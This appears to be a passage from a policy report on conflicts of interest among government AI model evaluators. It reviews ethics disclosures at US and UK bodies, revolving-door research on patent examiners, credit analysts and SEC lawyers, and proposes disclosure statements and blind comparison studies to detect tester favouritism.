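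The same review found that the department issued three conflict-of-interest waivers in 2025 and consulted the Office of Government Ethics beforehand on only one. The review does not name the recipients or give separate figures for the centre, so it does not show how well the centre handles its own staff's conflicts.

Kratsios's office has a similar imbalance. The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) counted seven public filers there and 128 confidential ones. Of the newcomers who had filed late in 2024, before Kratsios arrived, two had conflicts with their duties that should have been resolved. The inspectors found no such cases in the 2025 reports. They did not name the two people, their former employers or the work involved, so an outsider cannot tell whether either person influenced AI policy.

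Outsiders can't read confidential forms, so they depend on ethics officials to catch problems. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) found that agencies had 274 fewer of these officials in 2025.

Technical staff sometimes appear in public records. The Office of Government Ethics keeps a public register of certificates of divestiture, which includes one issued in 2024 to Paul Christiano at the Commerce Department. The office's *Certificate of Divestiture* (2025) form shows that each certificate identifies the person and has a list of assets attached. But people request certificates to defer tax, so an engineer who sold shares without one, or kept them and stayed out of the company's tests, would not appear in the register. No comparable public list of recusals exists.

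### What Britain publishes

Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, is easier to check than most American officials because his terms are published. Much less is public about the people who run the tests. The parent department publishes exit conditions for senior civil servants, and the institute's job adverts name some of its staff's former employers without saying how many people came from each. An outsider can't learn from these documents whether a current tester owns shares in a developer or which models they avoid testing.

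### Publishing interests without names

An evaluation body could tell outsiders much of what they need to know without identifying anyone. The simplest way would be a short statement of interests in each evaluation report. For the invented team of ten described earlier, the statement on Developer A's model might read:

> Seven people tested this model. None had worked for the developer in the past year, and none held shares in it or its main competitors. Three colleagues took no part because they had recently worked for the developer. The agency issued no waivers.

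The one-year rule doesn't cover competitors' models, so the statement should also give the number of testers who recently worked for a competitor.

The body could also publish a yearly count of recusals by company. Readers could then see if one company had supplied so many of the staff that the body struggled to test that company's models. Agencies already report some ethics figures without names in the Office of Government Ethics' *Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire*, and the office posts each response online.

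To produce accurate statements, the body would need better information than Form 450 provides. GAO reports that agencies can ask staff for more if the Office of Government Ethics approves. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, requires filers to disclose every financial interest in the companies it significantly regulates. An AI evaluation body could ask about interests in developers and their main suppliers, including the value of any shares.

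One objection is privacy. If a team has three safeguards testers, a reader could probably work out from online profiles which of them used to work for Developer A. Revealing past jobs does little harm because the profiles are already public. Shareholdings are more sensitive, so the body could report them only for the whole team. It could also combine small numbers in the yearly count.

The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. Engineers who have already accepted lower pay may not want their former employer to become a political issue. After what happened to Collin Burns, testers from Anthropic might fear that a published count would draw attention to them. The administration can already find out where its staff used to work, so publication would mainly inform Congress, the press and other companies. A developer unhappy with its results could use the statement to attack the testers. But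 it can already attack them over their old jobs, and a clear statement that none of them had a stake in the outcome would be a good defence.

A statement of interests seems worth these risks if it gives only numbers. For classified tests, the body could send it to the relevant congressional committees. Outsiders would still have to trust the numbers, but the Office of Government Ethics already examines samples of confidential forms and could compare some of them with the published statements.

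Developers submit their models to the American and British bodies voluntarily, so they would not need a new law to ask for a statement of interests before handing one over.

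## What is known about the effects

No published study measures whether having worked for an AI developer changes what an evaluator finds. A statement of interests could disclose the earlier job, but not its effect on the findings. The best evidence comes from patent examiners, credit analysts and government lawyers, who make enough decisions for researchers to compare. Most of it concerns people who leave for industry rather than people who come from it.

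### Favours to a future employer

The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether to grant patents. Many examiners later take better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched just over a million applications to the examiner who handled each one and the firm that filed it, then identified which firms later hired which examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical speciality, so examiners can't pick easy ones from a favourite firm.

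Patent examiners granted patents to firms that later hired them 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than to other firms, while the overall grant rate was 63%. The lower figure adjusts for how lenient each examiner generally is and how successful each firm's applications usually are. The patents they granted to these future employers also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

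Two of the researchers' checks make it less likely that examiners simply admired certain firms, and so approved their applications and later applied for jobs there. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, where they might have found work instead. And their leniency towards future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth but 16 points in years of strong growth, though admiration for a firm shouldn't depend on whether firms are hiring.

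The study's main weakness is that examiners weren't randomly assigned to future employers, so an affinity between an examiner and a firm could explain part of the result. The result could also arise without explicit deals, because an examiner may avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for a job. Favouritism is also easy at the patent office, because one person decides each application and busy supervisors mostly approve junior examiners' decisions with little scrutiny.

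Credit analysts seem to do something similar. They work for agencies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and some leave to join companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but the study found no inflation in their ratings of other companies.

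The effect was modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. The true effect might be somewhat larger, because analysts at the other agencies could have been hoping for jobs at the same companies. The study was possible because US law has required rating agencies since 2010 to disclose when an analyst joins a company they helped to rate. The agencies must also review that analyst's past work. An evaluation body could do the same whenever a tester leaves for a developer.

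Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier studies of bank examiners, including one by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, tended not to find evidence of capture. But those studies compared states or time periods, so they could not show how an individual examiner treated a particular future employer.

### Tough work that gets people hired

The evidence on trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mostly points against the idea that they go easy on prospective employers. Former Representative Barney Frank thought it obvious that analysts would go easy on a company they wanted to join. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes him as saying that criticising a company and then hoping it will hire you "goes against what we know about human nature".

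deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

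SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a firm with a typical amount of this work, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had ended in 28% higher damages. They were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve a charge against the chief executive. The firms that most needed people who understood the SEC had apparently hired its more aggressive lawyers.

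A few results fit favouritism instead. Among SEC lawyers who later joined these specialist firms, those based in Washington, who had better access to senior officials, were less likely to work on civil cases that were accompanied by criminal ones. Companies also paid lower damages when their law firms employed more former SEC lawyers. Those lawyers may have influenced their old colleagues or may just have been good at defending clients.

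The study covers only cases that the SEC brought. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could have dropped an investigation before it became a case, and the SEC does not publish those decisions. The researchers looked for indirect signs of this in cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly ignore, and found none. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that he did not dispute the findings but doubted that any single study could track every effect of the revolving door.

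The lawyers' future employers were also one step removed from the companies they prosecuted, and none of the lawyers joined a law firm they had litigated against. An evaluator who joins the developer whose model they tested is in a more awkward position, closer to a credit analyst's.

The prospect of a job at an investment bank can give credit analysts a reason to be rigorous. Kempf (2020) traced the careers of analysts who rated securitised debt, which is built from pools of loans. Investment banks that sold this debt more often hired the accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate as their chances of being hired rose. This may not apply to government AI evaluators, mainly because investors eventually find out whether a rating was right, while a dangerous ability that an evaluator misses may go unnoticed for years.

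### How both can be true

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person can do better work in general and still favour one future employer. In an earlier version of the paper, Kempf found that analysts who later joined investment banks were more accurate than their colleagues, except on debt that their future employers were selling. According to ProMarket, an economics website, the analysts' ratings of this debt started becoming less accurate just before they left.

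The patent data show much the same pattern. Overall, patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6% to 9% more citations than patents granted by other examiners. Only the patents they granted to future or prospective employers received fewer.

An invented example shows how this could happen in AI testing. An experienced tester usually finds eight serious weaknesses in each model, and a less experienced one finds six. The experienced tester hopes to join Developer A and finds only five in each of its models. If both test the same ten models in a year, two of them from Developer A, the experienced tester finds 74 weaknesses and the other finds 60. A manager looking at the totals would rightly value the experienced tester, but the less experienced one would have found more weaknesses in Developer A's models.

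The exception Kempf found covered only a small fraction of the debt these analysts rated. It could matter much more in AI testing, because if five developers submitted equal numbers of models, each would account for a fifth of the work.

Favouritism also seems to be concentrated near the end of a government job. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) cites research finding that Federal Communications Commission members who later worked in industry increased their support for it by nearly 11% in their last year in office. It also summarises Katic and Kim (2024) as finding that companies got better treatment from regulators they were about to hire, mostly just before the move. The SEC evidence on timing is mixed. Lawyers in their last year charged chief executives less often, but the 15 lawyers whose earlier and later cases could be compared showed no clear change.

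This pattern is a good reason to make evaluators step aside when job talks begin. But the patent examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them, and this rule would not have covered most of that leniency.

### What officials give up to keep their options open

Some officials will accept lower pay to make a later move to industry easier. The evidence comes from the one-year lobbying bar on senior federal staff. The bar applies once an official's salary reaches a threshold, so those who want to join industry have a reason to stay just below it.

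Charles-Cadogan describes a 2025 study in which Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined the payroll records of 22 million federal employees and found significantly more people than expected just under the pay threshold. In agencies with broad powers, little political supervision and frequent contact with high-paying industries, they estimated that 49% of regulators were responding to the prospect of an industry job, and that these regulators gave up 7.4% of their potential pay. Regulators who moved to industry also started fewer enforcement actions and wrote rules that cost companies less to follow.

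The clustering of salaries is convincing evidence that officials value a later job. It is weaker evidence that wanting that job makes them lenient, because officials who plan to leave may do different work from those who stay, and a rule that costs less can be a better rule. Researchers also could not repeat the test on most AI evaluators, because their salaries are too far below the threshold.

Companies also seem to gain from hiring former officials. Charles-Cadogan reports that Emery and Faccio (2025) found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing recent regulators, and that renegotiation later made some of these contracts more expensive. The former officials' contacts could explain this, but so could their knowledge of how to write a good bid.

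### People who come from industry

Evaluation bodies that hire from AI companies need to know whether these recruits are more lenient toward industry than others. The SEC study is one of the few direct tests. deHaan and colleagues were able to trace the lawyer's background for 195 lawyer-case pairs. The lawyer had come from a private law firm in 141 of them and from elsewhere, such as law school, in the other 54. Damages, criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives did not differ systematically between the two groups.

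That is mildly reassuring, but a sample this small could miss a modest effect. The researchers also tested only whether lawyers from private practice were softer in general. They did not test whether these lawyers favoured their former firms' clients, which is closer to the worry about an engineer who tests a former employer's model.

Evidence from European banking is less comforting. Colonnello and colleagues (2023), as described by Charles-Cadogan, studied former financial executives on the boards of bank supervisors before the euro area centralised much of this supervision. Their presence went with higher bank valuations, faster growth and lower regulatory capital, which protects a bank against losses. Higher valuations could mean that investors expected more competent supervision, but lower capital looks more like a result of leniency. The study shows only an association, and it concerns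 board members, whose role is closer to that of an evaluation body's head than to that of its testers.

The patent study also found that examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near the university they had attended, while examiners who stayed in government did not. The prospect of working there seems to have mattered more than the old connection, since loyalty to a familiar place should have affected both groups. But an engineer on leave from a developer has a much stronger tie to that employer than an examiner has to a university town, and also has a job to go back to.

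### What studies of AI policy have measured

The best-known study of industry influence on AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), is based on 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

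Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Some said the revolving door was not yet a major problem, while others expected it to become one once governments began to enforce rules. One expert compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible specialists were independent of the industry. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and none suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry.

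One former congressional staffer said that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because technical staff spot unworkable proposals or because they share the industry's assumptions, and the remark supports both explanations equally.

These interviews help identify what to study. But the counts record what experts considered important, and the list they saw may have shaped their answers. The interviews also took place before evaluation bodies had done much testing, so they provide little evidence of how testers behave.

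*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, coded 100 news articles for 27 ways in which companies might capture regulation. It found 249 instances, ten of which involved the revolving door: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official held a stake in a company while in office.

The number of cases depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. Six of the ten cases came from 25 articles in a collection compiled by experts. The other four came from 75 Reuters articles found through a more systematic search. Coding the articles also took a lot of judgement. The two people who coded each article at first agreed completely on only 21 of the 100, and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call their work descriptive and did not try to measure whether any of these moves changed a government decision.

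*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 written public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups did in comments of the same length. The study found little support for the idea that companies control what regulators know through public comments alone. Its data would not include advice that regulators get from a colleague who used to work at a developer.

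None of the three studies compares evaluators hired from AI companies with other evaluators, or follows evaluators who later joined an AI company. There is therefore no proof that industry hires either weaken or improve AI testing.

### How far the other fields resemble AI testing

| | What they decide | Who may hire them later | What outsiders can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Whether to grant a patent | Law firms that file applications | Many decisions by the same examiner |
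| Credit analysts | How safe a debt is | The rated company, or a bank that sells the debt | Other agencies' ratings of the same debt |
| SEC lawyers | How hard to press a case | Law firms that defend companies | Court records of damages and charges |
| AI evaluators | Which tests to run and what to conclude | The developer itself | Often a short report, or nothing |

Credit rating is the closest match. Like an evaluation report, a rating is an expert opinion about a company that usually chose to be judged. Most evaluation bodies can't fine a developer or ban its model, so a lenient evaluator has no patent to grant and no penalty to reduce. They could still help the developer in less visible ways:

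- choosing tests that its models are known to do well on
- giving up early on a safeguard that might break with another week's work
- writing that a model "showed some ability" to attack a network when it had taken the network over
- telling the company about a flaw but leaving it out of the public report.

All of these can have innocent explanations. The testers' access may have run out, the evidence may have been weak, or publishing the flaw may have been dangerous. Officials can also order testers to stay silent, whatever the testers prefer, as they did at the US centre in 2026.

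AI evaluators usually work in teams, which should make favouritism harder than at the patent office. Developers also benefit from learning about flaws privately and in time to fix them. A tester hoping for a job could therefore impress a developer by finding many flaws, then please it by describing them gently in public. In that case, favouritism would appear as a difference between the private and public reports. A study that counted only the flaws in private reports might rate testers who want a job with the developer as the best.

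Government evaluation bodies depend on developers' goodwill, so even a tester who came from a university and has no wish to work in industry has a reason to be tactful. Lenient reports would therefore not by themselves prove that the movement of staff between companies and government was to blame.

It is also unclear whom a biased tester would favour. The patent examiners extended half or more of their leniency to other firms near their future employer. In AI, nearly every developer that submits a model is a possible employer. If a tester went easy on all of them, a comparison between developers would not reveal the bias.

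### A blind comparison

Two institutes could test the same models without seeing each other's results, just as rating agencies judge the same companies. The British and American bodies are the obvious candidates. Their assessment of Kimi K3 would not count, because they produced it together. A proper comparison could work as follows:

1. Both institutes receive the same version of a model, with the same access and the same number of days.
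2. Before starting, each writes down which tests it will run and what result it would find worrying.
3. An ethics official at each institute records the testers' past employers and shareholdings.
4. Each institute gives its results and draft report to an outside body before seeing the other's.
5. Readers who don't know the developer or the institute score how strongly each report is worded.
6. Three years later, researchers add which testers have since joined which developers.

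Suppose that several people at Institute 1 used to work for Developer A, and that nobody at Institute 2 did. The average number of serious weaknesses they find in each model might look like this:

| | Developer A's models | Other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Institute 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Institute 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Shortfall at Institute 1 | 3 | 1 |

Institute 1 finds one fewer weakness than Institute 2 in other developers' models, perhaps because its team is smaller. The gap is two weaknesses larger for Developer A's models, and that increase is suspicious. Researchers could make the same calculation for abandoned tests, the wording of reports, and flaws that appear in the private report but not the public one.

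Recusal complicates the comparison. If Institute 1 keeps former Developer A employees from testing Developer A's models for a year, a shortfall during that year may only mean that the best-qualified testers were excluded. Researchers would need to separate tests done during the bar from tests done after it. They should also check whether these employees judge competitors' models unusually harshly, since the one-year rule lets them test those models immediately.

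The larger problem is the small number of models. Suppose the gap between the institutes' counts has a standard deviation of three weaknesses across models. For an 80% chance of detecting an extra shortfall of two, researchers would need about 22 models from Developer A and 88 from the others. If five developers each submitted two models a year, that would take 11 years. The institutes could finish sooner by including public models, which they can test without permission, although they would not get versions with the safeguards removed.

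An experiment on wording would be quicker. Researchers could give evaluators the record of a finished test and ask them to choose any follow-up tests and write the conclusion. Everyone would get the same record, but half would see it labeled with the name of a developer they used to work for and half with a competitor's. Any consistent difference would come from the name. The evaluators would need to agree beforehand to studies that might mislead them, and some would probably guess the purpose.

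With 100 write-ups, 50 under each name, such an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. Detecting a difference as small as the effect in credit ratings would take about 3,100 write-ups, far more than the existing evaluation bodies could easily produce. The smaller experiment could therefore detect blatant favouritism within months, but finding no difference would not rule out the milder favouritism found among credit analysts.
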